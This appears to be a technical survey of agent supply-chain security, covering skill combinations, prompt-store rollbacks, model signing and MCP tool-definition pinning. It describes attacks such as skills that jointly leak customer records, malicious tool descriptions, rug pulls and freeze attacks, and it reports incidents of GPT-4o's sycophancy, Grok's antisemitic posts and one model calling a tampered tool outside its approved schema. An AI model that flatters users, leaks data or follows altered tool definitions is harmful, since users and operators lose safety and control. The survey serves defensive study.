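A set of files that worked well can also stop working when one of them changes. In *Harness Continual Learning*, Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the term "harness-level forgetting" for cases where an update to an agent's prompts, memory, skills or routing rules makes the agent fail at something it used to do reliably, even though the model's weights haven't changed. For instance, a revised skill can change how the agent uses a tool, and a new memory entry can change what it retrieves for an old question.

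In one experiment, an agent worked through four sets of reading, logic and math questions and revised its own harness as it went. Before accepting a revision, the system reran 80 saved cases from each earlier set. It rejected the revision if the agent now failed too many of the cases it had previously solved. The researchers measured forgetting as the average drop from the agent's best score on each earlier set to its final score on that set.

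| Solved cases that a revision may break | Average forgetting | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39% | 61.25% |
| 1 | 1.22% | 63.46% |
| 3 | 2.00% | 62.04% |
| No limit | 3.45% | 60.13% |

The strictest rule prevented most but not all of the forgetting, because the saved cases were only a sample. It also blocked some useful revisions, which is probably why accuracy was highest when a revision was allowed to break one saved case. The size of the effect varied widely. In a simulation of household tasks, forgetting was 10.94% with no limit and 2.64% under the strictest rule. In another test, which used similar question sets and a different DeepSeek model, the figures were 0.40% and 0.27%.

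These experiments measured task success, not whether agents followed safety rules. An agent that stopped asking for approval before large refunds would be failing in the same way, but the failure could easily go unnoticed in an average over hundreds of cases. A company would need saved test cases for each important rule and should tolerate no failures among them.

### Checking capabilities over the whole set

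The most direct remedy is to list what every installed skill can do and check the combined list. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that checking each part separately isn't enough. The proof needs only two capabilities and one forbidden result. For example, suppose one skill can read customer records and another can send email. Neither can leak the records alone, but an agent with both installed can.

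Security researchers have known this for decades, as Spera acknowledges. A more useful result for defenders is that if a set of capabilities is safe, every subset of it is safe too. One check of all installed capabilities therefore covers every combination of them, and the time it takes grows only in proportion to the number of capabilities and the size of the rules.

Wang, Qian and colleagues built a check of this kind, which takes less than a millisecond per installation. It adds the new skill's capabilities to those of the skills already installed, and warns the user or blocks the new skill if this completes a forbidden combination that wasn't already present. So once a user has accepted one skill that lets the agent both read files and send data, the check gives no further warning about that combination.

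A second mode avoids this by listing every risky pair that the new skill would form. But 20 skills chosen at random from the study's individually safe ones would form about 42 flagged pairs, and the researchers estimate that only about 8 of those would be real risks. Many users would probably stop reading the warnings.

The check also depends on an accurate list of capabilities. If a skill can send data but its label doesn't say so, the check will miss every harmful combination that relies on that skill to send data. Given how many mismatches Wu and colleagues found, a loader shouldn't rely on skill authors' declarations. The check also can't find kinds of harm that aren't on the list of forbidden combinations.

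### Containment proofs

Formal proofs could make the declarations more reliable. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a tool that tries to prove that a skill can't use more than its declared capabilities. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, it raised no false alarms but missed about 20 of the malicious ones. Its analysis of information flow found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed.

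A skill can do harm through its text as well as its scripts, because the text influences what the model does. The proof in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) treats the model as an adversary that may request anything. It relies on the program running the agent to intercept every tool call and refuse any that the skill hasn't declared, so the guarantee fails if some calls bypass that program.

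Even a perfect proof of this kind covers only one skill's limits. The customer-record skill and the email skill both stay within their limits when one reads records and the other sends email. SkillFortify can also choose compatible versions for a whole set of skills, and it handles 1,000 skills in a median of 27 milliseconds. But its model applies capability limits to each skill separately, so this pair could satisfy them all. The proofs are most useful for providing trustworthy labels that a check of the whole set can use.

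The computation needed to prove more about the whole set grows quickly. One of Metere's methods searches every sequence of tool calls up to a fixed length. With 10 declared capabilities and a limit of 8 calls, there are about 214 million sequences. If a second skill brought the total to 20 capabilities, there would be about 38 billion.

### Isolation

An operator can keep skills from sharing data and permissions instead of predicting every harmful combination. But complete isolation would make many agents useless. A refund agent, for example, has to read an order and then write to the customer about it.

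*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the limits to the data instead. Each piece of data carries a list of places it may be sent, and when a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only to places that are on all their lists. The company could allow a customer's record to be sent only to that customer, and the same limit would apply to a summary of the record. The email skill could still send suppliers messages that contain no customer data.

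Jiang and colleagues implemented this as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, so neither needs changing. They claim protection only for data that visibly passes through the proxy, and only if the tools' declarations are trustworthy. A script in a skill that reads a file and sends it directly would bypass the proxy.

The rule can also miss data that becomes sensitive only when combined. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) studies tool results that reveal little separately but together let an agent infer something private about the user. If the rule lets each result leave the company, it may also let out a conclusion drawn from all of them.

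### Re-testing and the number of combinations

None of these remedies shows how the assembled agent will behave, so the company also has to test it. This is difficult because there are so many combinations. A set of *n* skills contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples.

| Skills | Pairs | Triples | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
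| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | About 1.1 trillion |

Doubling the number of skills roughly quadruples the pairs and multiplies the triples by eight or more. The order in which an agent uses skills can also matter, and the 1,140 triples among 20 skills can be ordered in 6,840 ways. Tests need repeating because models don't behave the same way every time. If the company tested each pair and triple among 20 skills on one task, ignoring order, and repeated each test five times, as Xie and colleagues did, it would need 6,650 runs. Updating a single skill would mean retesting the 19 pairs and 171 triples that include it.

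Testing only suspicious skills may not reduce the work much. *SkillProbe* (2026) describes a scan of the 2,500 most downloaded skills in which all 499 skills with a recognized risk link formed one connected network. But over 90% of the popular skills failed the scan, so its standards may be too strict to show which combinations most need testing.

Spera's shortcut doesn't apply to tests of behavior. A safe set of capabilities stays safe when you remove one, but removing a skill may also remove text that restrains the model. In Wang, Qian and colleagues' control, the models complied with the harmful request most often when they had no skills. So an agent that passes its tests with 20 skills might fail them after you remove one.

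Approval by testing applies to one exact set of files and one model, and it lapses when either changes. A company can sign the set it tested as a single release and rerun its saved test cases before the next release. It can also keep each set small so that there are fewer combinations to test. Four agents with five skills each have a total of 80 pairs and triples of skills, compared with 1,330 for one agent with all 20 skills. The lower total applies only if the four agents can't freely pass data to one another.

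## System prompts and model weights

A test of an agent applies only to the exact prompt and weights tested, so a company needs to know which ones the agent is using. This should be easy for the prompt, which is a short text that the company usually wrote itself. But the weights may be hundreds of gigabytes from another developer, or may never leave that developer's servers.

### Where companies keep their prompts

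The simplest place to keep a prompt is in the application's source code. Changes to the prompt then go through the same review as other code, and the version history shows who made them. But rolling back the application also rolls back the prompt. If a company reinstalls last month's version to get rid of a crash, it also restores the refund rules in last month's prompt.

A prompt store lets a company change prompts without releasing the application again, because the application fetches its prompt from the store while it runs. Langfuse's *Prompt Version Control* describes a store in which every saved prompt gets a version number, and movable labels such as "production" each point to one version. An application that doesn't ask for a particular version or label gets the one labelled "production". The company releases version 12 by moving that label to it, and withdraws it by moving the label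 back to 11. Pydantic, which offers a similar service, also describes rollback as moving a label.

Moving the label back is much faster than fetching an offline key to sign a new release. But, as with other manual downgrades, the application can't distinguish the operator from somebody who has taken over an account. If the application refused lower version numbers, moving the label back would no longer work, and the company would have to release the old text under a new number, as in The Update Framework (TUF).

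A prompt store relies on account permissions where TUF relies on signing keys. Langfuse can protect a label so that only a project's administrators and owners can move it. On its hosted service, this requires the Enterprise plan or an add-on to the Pro plan. Without this protection, an ordinary project member can change the prompt that every customer gets.

Caching can also keep an old prompt in use. Langfuse's client software caches each prompt for 60 seconds by default. According to Langfuse's *I'm not seeing the latest version of my prompt. Why?*, the first request after that still gets the old copy while the client fetches the new one in the background. The delay is trivial on a busy service, but a long-running agent that requests its prompt once a night would use the old prompt for an extra night.

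If the fetch fails, the client keeps using its old copy (Langfuse, 2024). This keeps the application running through an outage, but anyone who can block the connection can use it to freeze the prompt. A developer can also supply a fallback prompt for when the store is unavailable and the client has no copy. The fallback may be older than anything the store would serve, because developers can easily forget to update it when the main prompt changes.

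The company is best placed to notice an old prompt. The safer way to do so is for the agent's software to log the digest of each prompt it sends to the model, and to raise an alarm if the current release doesn't list that digest. Checking the store is less reliable because it shows only which version an application should be using. Pydantic's service can also send different versions to different groups of customers, so an employee who checks the default prompt might miss an old one that only business customers receive.

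### Two failures of Grok's prompt

Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, had two serious prompt failures in 2025. xAI attributed the first to an unauthorized change and the second to its own update.

In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, circumventing the company's review process. A rollback check wouldn't have stopped the change, because the text was new, but a signature check would have if the person couldn't use the signing key. xAI promised to tighten controls on prompt changes, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish Grok's prompts on GitHub.

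Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update late on July 7 had reintroduced "a set of deprecated instructions", which xAI had kept but no longer intended to use. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to understand and reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

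It is unclear from the statement when xAI had last used these instructions, or whether a newer rule had replaced them. Still, this is close to an accidental rollback, and it shows how much harm a few outdated lines can do. xAI's staff had to run experiments to find those lines. With a log of prompt digests, they would have seen immediately that the text had changed, but not which lines caused the trouble.

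Outsiders had even less information. Willison found that the line about political correctness didn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company updated those prompts by hand, and Willison suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live. Before xAI gave its explanation, his best guess had been that two other lines were responsible.

Willison also quotes Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the prompt alone, because a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, the danger of an old prompt depends heavily on the weights it is used with.

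### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

A model's weights can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that the company released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

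During those 24 hours, some of ChatGPT's servers were presumably running the faulty weights and others the replacement weights. The emergency prompt, which OpenAI had written for the faulty weights, may therefore have run with both. A company that fixes a model through its prompt and then replaces the weights has to decide when to remove the fix from the prompt.

Users couldn't easily tell which version they had. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it, and ChatGPT called the model GPT-4o throughout. The company had released five major updates under that name in about a year. If an old version had returned by mistake, users would also have seen a familiar name with slightly different behavior.

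OpenAI's own tests also missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's customers have far less data than OpenAI had, so a company that relies on behavior alone to detect a change of weights could easily miss one. It should compare digests wherever it can get them.

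### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

Anyone can compute digests for a model that its developer publishes for download. Such a model is a folder of files, including the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works with. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that signing these files separately could cause "integrity drift". It recommends a single signed list that covers all of them.

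*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, describes the OMS format for signing models. A program computes a digest for every file in the model's folder, lists the files with their digests, and signs the list. It saves the result as a separate signature file and leaves the model's own files unchanged. For very large files, it can compute digests of smaller portions in parallel.

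Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes two verification steps for the format's reference software. The program first checks that the signature on the list is valid and comes from the identity or key the user specified. It then computes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the list. NVIDIA, which also uses OMS for its skills, recommends strict verification, which also fails if someone has added a file that isn't on the list.

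However, the signer can leave files out of the signature. An example in the documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing* excludes the README file, which is harmless. If a developer excluded a configuration file, the signature would remain valid even if someone changed that file.

A complete signed list of a model's files protects against mix-and-match attacks within that model, because new weights with an old tokenizer don't match any list the developer signed. It doesn't protect against rollback or freeze attacks, because the list has no expiry date and the verifier keeps no record of earlier releases to compare it with. Maruseac and colleagues mention the model's version only as something they hope to add later. Even with a version number in the list, a client would have to store the last one it accepted to detect a rollback.

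In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) points out that a signature check alone accepts anything the developer has ever signed. An attacker who controls the storage can therefore substitute an older release or a different model by the same developer. Kliukovkin has proposed a verification step for KServe, a widely used program for running models on clusters of servers. Besides checking the signature, this step would compare the model's name and, where available, its version with what the operator expects. The proposal leaves open how to ensure that a release is recent.

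Developers who sign through Sigstore also leave a record in a public log. Google (2025) says this rules out split-view attacks, in which one user receives a different model from everyone else. But the log keeps old releases, as the log for Go libraries does, so an attacker could still give one user last year's model.

A company could get the missing protection from TUF without moving the weights. The OMS signature file is small and contains the digests of all the model's files. If the company adds this file to its own TUF repository, snapshot 31 will cover the weights along with the prompt, the tool manifest and the refund skill. The weights can stay on any server, since a client will reject them if they don't match the digests.

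### Commits and branches

Many developers publish their models on Hugging Face, which stores each one in a repository with a version history. A user can request a model by branch name, such as "main", to get the latest version on that branch, or by commit identifier to get one saved state of the repository.

A company that loads model weights by branch name can end up running two versions at once. KServe starts more copies of a model as demand rises, and it usually downloads the weights again for each copy. If the developer updates the branch at noon, copies started that afternoon will have the new weights while those started in the morning still have the old ones. The agent's behavior could then vary from one request to the next, even without an attack.

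Checking the branch before starting a copy doesn't fully solve this because, as Kliukovkin notes, the branch can move between the check and the download. Using a fixed commit identifier avoids that problem, but the client still has to verify that it received the right files, and KServe's downloader accepts whatever bytes the server returns. The operator would do better to record the expected digest in the company's own settings and have the downloader check it.

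In Kliukovkin's tests with 140 GB of data, doing the check during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, whereas reading the files again afterward added 53%. The proposed step would also refuse to start a model whose signature was missing, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature.

### Model files that have to match

A model learns during training what each number from its tokenizer stands for. With another tokenizer, the same number may stand for a different word, and the output may be nonsense, which is at least easy to notice.

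A wrong chat template is harder to spot. The template combines the system prompt, the user's messages and tool results into one text. It shows where each part begins by inserting markers that the model learned in training. If the markers are wrong, the model may still write fluently but be less reliable at telling the company's rules from a customer's message.

An adapter is a small file that modifies a model's weights, usually to specialize the model for a task. Its developer trains it on one version of the model. If a later version has the same internal dimensions, the adapter may load without an error, although nobody has tested the two together. Adapters often come from other publishers, so the base model's signature doesn't cover them. Settings such as the degree of randomness or the marker that ends the model's output may also need to change with the weights.

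Signatures often leave out some of the files released with a model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that people frequently change or add templates and metadata files after signing a model. The attack in the paper worked when the signature covered only part of the release. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but this is rare on open model hubs.

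### Signed originals and compressed copies

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy instead of the files that the developer signed. A quantized copy stores each weight with less precision, often in about four bits, so that the model fits into less memory. A third party usually makes the copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined how well an outsider could verify that such a copy comes from the signed original.

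A third party that quantizes a model can sign its copy, but the signature shows only who published it. To verify the contents, someone has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same bytes. That requires the original weights, the recipe, any calibration data, the tokenizer and template, and details of the quantization software.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, and could assess 198 of them. The original weights and calibration data were available for 148. But none of the 198 recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, and GGUF has no field for it. So none met the study's standard for independent verification.

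Some of the copies can be reproduced. The published information alone wasn't enough to reproduce any of the files in the most common four-bit format from four repositories that disclosed more than most. After the researchers worked out one compiler setting and, for some models, a more detailed recipe, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. If publishers adopted it and signed a record of their inputs, outsiders could check many more copies.

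The missing record matters for rollback because without it a user can't reliably tell which release of the original a copy came from. If a developer corrects a fault and signs new weights, users of the quantized copy keep the fault until the third party makes a new one, and their existing copy still passes every signature check. A client could detect that its copy was out of date if it had a signed record that included the digest of the original and a current list of the developer's releases.

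### Hosted models

Providers that keep the weights on their own servers typically offer both dated versions, which they promise not to change, and aliases, which they move to newer versions. An alias works like the "production" label in a prompt store, except that the provider moves it.

| How the operator identifies the model | Who can change the weights | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
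| Digest of the downloaded files | Nobody, without changing the digest | The exact bytes |
| Commit in a repository | Whoever controls the download, if the client doesn't check the files | The exact bytes, given a trusted digest |
| Branch in a repository | The publisher, at any time | Whether the bytes have changed since the last download |
| Dated version of a hosted model | The provider, by breaking its promise or by mistake | The name the server reports, and the model's behavior |
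| Alias of a hosted model | The provider, at any time | The name the server reports, and the model's behavior |

A dated version is the better choice for an agent that the company has tested, but providers retire old versions, usually after announcing a date. The company then has to move to other weights, whether or not its prompts and skills are ready. The change can make a large difference, as it did between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in the tests of skill combinations described earlier. A company should therefore test its agent on the new weights before the retirement date.

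A customer can't compute a digest of weights on a provider's server. It can send the same test questions every day and look for changes in the answers, but answers vary even when the weights stay the same, and a change might come from the provider's other software. Trusted execution environments, which Liu and Tsai mention, could provide better evidence. These are protected areas of a processor that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. If a provider ran its model in one and published the digests of its releases, a customer could in principle verify which weights had produced an answer.

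### Hardware rollback counters

All the rollback checks described so far depend on a stored version number. An attacker who can restore an old copy of the whole disk also restores the old number, so the client has no record of anything newer. Phone makers have to plan for this because a thief may have physical access to the phone.

They use a counter that the hardware can raise but never lower. Some chips use tiny fuses that can each blow only once, while others use a small protected memory that ordinary software can't rewrite. When the phone starts, it compares the version number in the signed operating system with the counter and doesn't run anything older. The phone raises the counter after a new version starts successfully.

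Trusted execution environments, also called secure enclaves, need a counter for a similar reason. An enclave often stores its data encrypted on an ordinary disk. An attacker can't read or alter the data but can put back last week's copy, which still decrypts correctly. The enclave needs a counter kept outside the disk to recognize that the copy is old.

The protection can extend to other files if they are part of the operating system's release. The cryptocurrency wallet design in *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (Kim, Yun and Jang, 2025) packages the wallet's software modules with a specific Android system image and relies on Android's Verified Boot to block rollbacks.

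None of the model-signing and model-serving designs above uses such a counter for weights. A model built into a phone's system image would get the protection automatically, as the wallet modules do, but one that an app downloads later would not.

A company running agents on its own servers could keep just the latest snapshot number in a hardware counter, instead of a counter for each file. If someone restored a disk whose trusted state ended at snapshot 29, the client would refuse to start the agent because the counter stood at 31. The same check would help agents in containers, which otherwise lose their trusted state after every task.

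But a hardware counter that can't go down makes a fast-forward attack worse, because TUF recovers from such an attack by deleting the false version number. A thief with the timestamp and snapshot keys could push the counter to its maximum and permanently block every later release. Storing the version of the root metadata would be safer, because only the offline root keys can raise it. But the root version changes rarely, so the counter would block old releases only after the company had also replaced the keys that signed them.

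## Tool definitions served over the Model Context Protocol

Like a hosted model, a remote tool runs on someone else's server. The client receives only the tool's definition, which an operator can read and compute a digest of. But the server sends the definition again each time a client requests it, so there may be no released file to sign.

### A live answer

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns definitions of the tools it currently offers. The application running the agent puts these definitions into the model's context, so a tool's description can influence the model from then on, even if the agent never uses the tool. When the model chooses a tool and fills in the arguments, the client sends them in a `tools/call` request, and the server runs the tool and returns the result.

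Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has required a server to send the same tool list on every connection, although the list may vary with the user's credentials. This helps a company that reviews a list once for many agents, but a malicious server can ignore the rule and send the reviewer a different list from the one it sends the agents. Servers send change notifications only to clients that have opened a channel for them. The notifications don't describe the change, so the client has to request the list again.

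A secure connection can confirm which server answered, but not that the tool definitions are the ones the developer meant to publish, because whoever controls the server can send anything. An attacker with that control is stronger than a hostile mirror in The Update Framework (TUF), which can only repeat files that the publisher has signed.

In MCP, a shared gateway or caching proxy is a closer counterpart to a mirror. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) lets a server mark its tool list as public, and any such gateway or proxy may then store the list and serve it to any user. Because the list is unsigned, the client can't tell whether it received the current version, an old one or a forgery.

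### Rug pulls and rollbacks

The design document *Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)* describes a rug pull, using a weather tool as an example. A user approves the tool when it needs only a location. Its operator later changes it to collect more data, and the client doesn't prompt for approval again because it has already recorded one.

A rug pull introduces a new definition that nobody has approved, such as one with a parameter that the company has never reviewed. A rollback restores an old definition that somebody did approve. In the running example, manifest 7 added a spending limit to the payment tool's input schema, so a server that goes back to the definition in manifest 6 removes the limit.

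A client that only checks whether a reviewer has ever approved a definition will stop the rug pull but accept the rollback. To stop both, it has to compare the definition with the currently approved one. Rollbacks can also happen by accident if a developer reinstalls an old version of the server, just as reinstalling an application can bring back an old prompt.

### Pinning a definition

A client can pin each definition by its digest. It first puts the definition into a standard form, because JSON, the text format MCP uses, allows the same fields in any order. It then computes a digest over the fields it is designed to protect. A reviewer reads and approves the definition, and the client stores the digest with a copy of the text.

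Whenever the client receives the list again, it recalculates the digests and compares them with the earlier ones. It should do this before any description reaches the model. If a tool's digests differ, the client withholds that tool and shows the reviewer which fields changed.

Developers disagree about which fields of a tool definition a fingerprint should cover. The fingerprint in ai-tool-guard's *MCP* covers the tool's name and schema, so a change to the description alone would not alter it. Assay's *PLAN P56B Tool Definition Digest Binding 2026q2* (2026) includes the description and, in some cases, a label for the server, but leaves out the optional fields that control how an application displays or treats the tool.

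A client also needs a rule for tools it has never seen. It could pin the first definition it receives, but that definition may already be malicious. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design decision by the maker of an MCP gateway, rejects automatic pinning for security reasons and requires an administrator's approval. Each organization can choose whether to log a mismatch, warn about it or block the tool, because the company thought a strict allow-or-deny rule would discourage adoption. Logging and warning keep agents working, but presumably let the model read the changed definition before anyone has reviewed it.

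### One developer's test

jkelly-dev1, in *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project from 2026, measured how much the choice of fields matters. The developer wrote eight harmful changes and three harmless ones to a set of five tools. The test then compared 20 ways of computing the digest, which combined four sets of fields with five ways of standardizing them.

The table gives results for digests that ignored field order and expanded references within a schema. For the last column, the program also removed invisible characters and extra spaces from the text.

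| What the digest covers | Harmful changes caught, text left alone | Harmful changes caught, text cleaned up |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Name and description | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| All fields that the protocol defines | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Everything the server sent | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The developer assumes that an approval dialog shows the tool's name and description as cleaned-up text. Pinning only that text caught one of the eight changes and raised no false alarms, so an operator would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Pinning everything the server sent caught seven of the eight.

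Cleaning up the text removed one false alarm, caused by different spacing in a description. It also hid a harmful change made entirely of invisible characters, which could make a reviewer see the words in a different order from the one the model reads. It is safer to leave the text unchanged and accept an occasional unnecessary review.

Most of the changes that the narrow pin missed were in fields that the dialog didn't show. One was a setting, new in the July 2026 revision, that makes the client copy an argument into the header of its web request, where proxies can read it. The specification warns developers against using it for passwords and other secrets, but a user who approves a tool from its description gets no such warning.

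These figures come from eleven changes that one person chose. They show that a narrow pin can miss a lot, but not how many real attacks it would miss.

The developer also gave five of the changed definitions to two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and ran each definition six times alongside an unchanged version. Most of the changes had no measurable effect on either model. One reason is that some fields reach a model only if the application passes them on. Anthropic's API accepts only a name, a description and an input schema, so an application must drop the other fields or copy them into the description.

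The models differed on a change that loosened a tool's schema and added a parameter containing an outside address. Claude refused all six requests. GPT-5.6 Terra used the tool every time and sent an argument that wasn't in the approved schema, though it never filled in the address. Six trials per case is a small sample, but it is enough to show that an operator can't rely on the model to catch a change that the pin missed.

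### What a matching digest misses

The digest covers the tool's definition but not the program its behavior depends on. ETDI's example is a wallpaper tool whose operator changes the program to also upload the user's documents but keeps the old version label. If the definition also stays the same, its digest and signature will still match.

An operator who runs the server locally can pin its files and isolate it from the rest of the machine. With a remote server, the operator can't check what is running and has to limit the data that the agent sends to it.

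A definition can also refer to a schema in a separate online document, so anyone who can edit that document can change what the tool accepts. This was the eighth change in jkelly-dev1's test, and all 20 methods failed to detect it because the definition's bytes hadn't changed. A client should refuse to pin such a definition unless it can also pin the other document.

The content of a tool definition also does not identify the server it came from, and the Model Context Protocol warns that server names may not be unique. In another part of the test, a second server used the first one's name and offered an identical tool. A pin tied to the server's name accepted the impostor, but a pin tied to the command that started the server rejected it. For remote servers, the client can tie the pin to the web address in its own settings.

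Pinning does not prevent rollback if the old definition is still on the approved list. Suppose the company approves a new version of the payment tool in manifest 7 but forgets to remove the digest of the version in manifest 6. The server can then send the old definition again, and the client will accept it because its digest is on the list.

The company should retire the old digest when it approves the new one. If the payment company updates its servers gradually, some may still send manifest 6, so the old digest may need a short grace period. The client should also keep a record of retired digests. Otherwise, a reviewer alerted to a "changed" definition may find nothing wrong with it, especially if they approved the same text a few months earlier.

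A freeze is harder to notice because the definition the client receives doesn't change. If the payment company adds the spending limit after an accident, an attacker who controls a caching proxy can keep sending the definition without it. The digest still matches the client's pin, as it would if there had been no update. The attacker can also block the change notification. To detect the freeze, the client would need recent, signed information about which definition is current, and MCP doesn't provide any.

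### Lifetimes set by the server

The July 2026 revision added a way to limit how long clients keep a tool list. In *SEP-2549*, McCaffrey (2026) proposed that servers state a lifetime with each list, so that clients can request it again when the lifetime expires. A Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) is the formal way to change MCP. Clients had relied on change notifications, but many clients and servers had trouble keeping the necessary connections open.

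The server gives the lifetime in milliseconds, in a field named `ttlMs`. A client that receives a list at time *t* may treat it as fresh until *t* + `ttlMs`, so a value of 300,000 keeps the list fresh for five minutes. If a change notification arrives sooner, the client should treat the list as out of date immediately. According to the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's official Python client, caching is on by default and follows the lifetime the server gives.

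This works well with an honest server, whose operator knows how often its tools change. It doesn't protect against a malicious one, because the server sets both the definitions and the time until the client's next check. McCaffrey acknowledges that a malicious server could set a very long lifetime, but considers the risk minimal because clients can ignore the value. The risk is minimal only for clients whose developers have chosen to ignore the value.

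In a simulation by jkelly-dev1, a server sent an accurate tool definition once and then changed it. The server had stated a lifetime of five minutes, and the client made 12 calls, 30 seconds apart.

| How long the client kept the list | Requests for the list | Calls made before it noticed the change | Change detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the server allowed | 2 | 9 | 300 seconds |
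| At most 60 seconds | 6 | 1 | 60 seconds |
| Not at all | 12 | 0 | 30 seconds |

The official software limits the lifetime to 24 hours, so a server could delay detection by up to a day. An operator can set a much lower limit and make the client request the list again before a risky call, such as a large payment. The extra request adds little delay with a handful of tools but could be slow with hundreds. It detects only changes that appear in the definitions.

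The lifetime of an MCP tool list doesn't prevent freeze attacks, because it starts when the list arrives, whereas a TUF timestamp expires at a fixed time. If a proxy replays a year-old list, the client will treat it as fresh for another five minutes, and the proxy can then send it again.

Clients may also keep using an expired list if they can't get a new one. As with a cached prompt, this keeps agents working through an outage but lets an attacker who blocks the connection keep the old list in use indefinitely. An operator who cares more about safety can make the client stop using the tools instead.

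A server may divide a long tool list into pages, each with its own lifetime, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that the pages come from the same version of the list. Suppose the first page contains the payment tool and the second contains a tool for requesting approval. If the client renews only the first page, the agent may get a new payment tool with an old approval tool. A client that needs a consistent list should request it again from the beginning, but the server could still change the list between pages, and the client has no snapshot to check the result against.

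### Proposals for versions and signatures

ETDI would have developers sign each definition together with its version number and required permissions. The client stores the version and signature that the user approved. If the server sends a different version, the client asks for approval again. If the server changes the text without changing the version, the signature check fails.

This would stop most rug pulls that alter a definition, as long as the attacker doesn't have the developer's key or the user's approval for the new version. It protects less against rollback. A client that has moved from version 1 to version 2 would notice if version 1 came back, but ETDI doesn't describe a rule for refusing it. The client might ask the user to approve a definition they had already approved. ETDI doesn't give definitions an expiry date either, so a freeze would still work.

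ETDI also has a variant in which a central identity provider issues a signed token for each definition and can later revoke the token. A client learns of the revocation only if it checks with the provider. Short-lived tokens would limit how long a client could keep accepting a revoked one, in the same way as TUF's timestamps.

SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a SHA-256 digest for every tool. If everyone computed digests the same way, clients, gateways and reviewers could compare them. But a client must still calculate the digest itself, because a dishonest server could send the approved digest with a different definition. MCP Hangar plans a program that calculates digests locally, which would avoid this problem.

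SEP-1575 concerns tool versions. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026) described both SEPs as active in March and proposed its own versioning method, in which the model adopts some changes silently, mentions new features when convenient, and asks the user to reconnect if a change would break existing calls. This makes updates less disruptive, but it sorts changes only by compatibility. A harmful sentence in a tool description may not break any calls, so the client would need a separate security check before letting the model adopt it.

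The table shows where the main proposals stood in late November 2026, based partly on Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final SEPs.

| Proposal | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-2549 | Cache lifetimes | Final, and part of the July 2026 revision |
| SEP-1575 | Tool versions | Not among the accepted or final proposals |
| SEP-1766 | A digest for each tool | Not among the accepted or final proposals; still open in May 2026 |
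| ETDI | Signed, versioned definitions | Not among the accepted or final proposals |

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the July revision, includes the cache lifetimes but nothing on tool versions, digests or signatures. Model Context Protocol's roadmap (2026), updated in November, gives March 30, 2027 as the target for the next release and includes plans to add ETags, labels that web servers use to distinguish versions of a response. An ETag would help an honest server's clients avoid unnecessary downloads, but it wouldn't expose a dishonest server, since the server chooses the label.

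Model Context Protocol's *MCP Roadmap* (August 2026) doesn't include digests or signatures for tool definitions among its priorities. It says maintainers won't automatically reject other proposals but will give their limited review time to the priority areas first. A standard for signed tool definitions is therefore unlikely soon.

### The protocol or the gateway

One argument for acting now is that clients and gateways can already pin definitions without cooperation from the servers. A gateway sits between a company's agents and all their tools, so the company can enforce one policy for everyone. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, for example, specifies a gateway that checks every tool call against the company's rules and records each decision. MCP Hangar estimated that waiting for the official standard would delay its product by 6 to 12 months.

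A signature in the protocol would also do little against a server operator who turns malicious, since the operator could sign the harmful definition. Someone on the client's side would still have to review the change. A company may also reasonably want stricter rules for a payment tool than for a weather tool, and such differences are hard to specify in a protocol.

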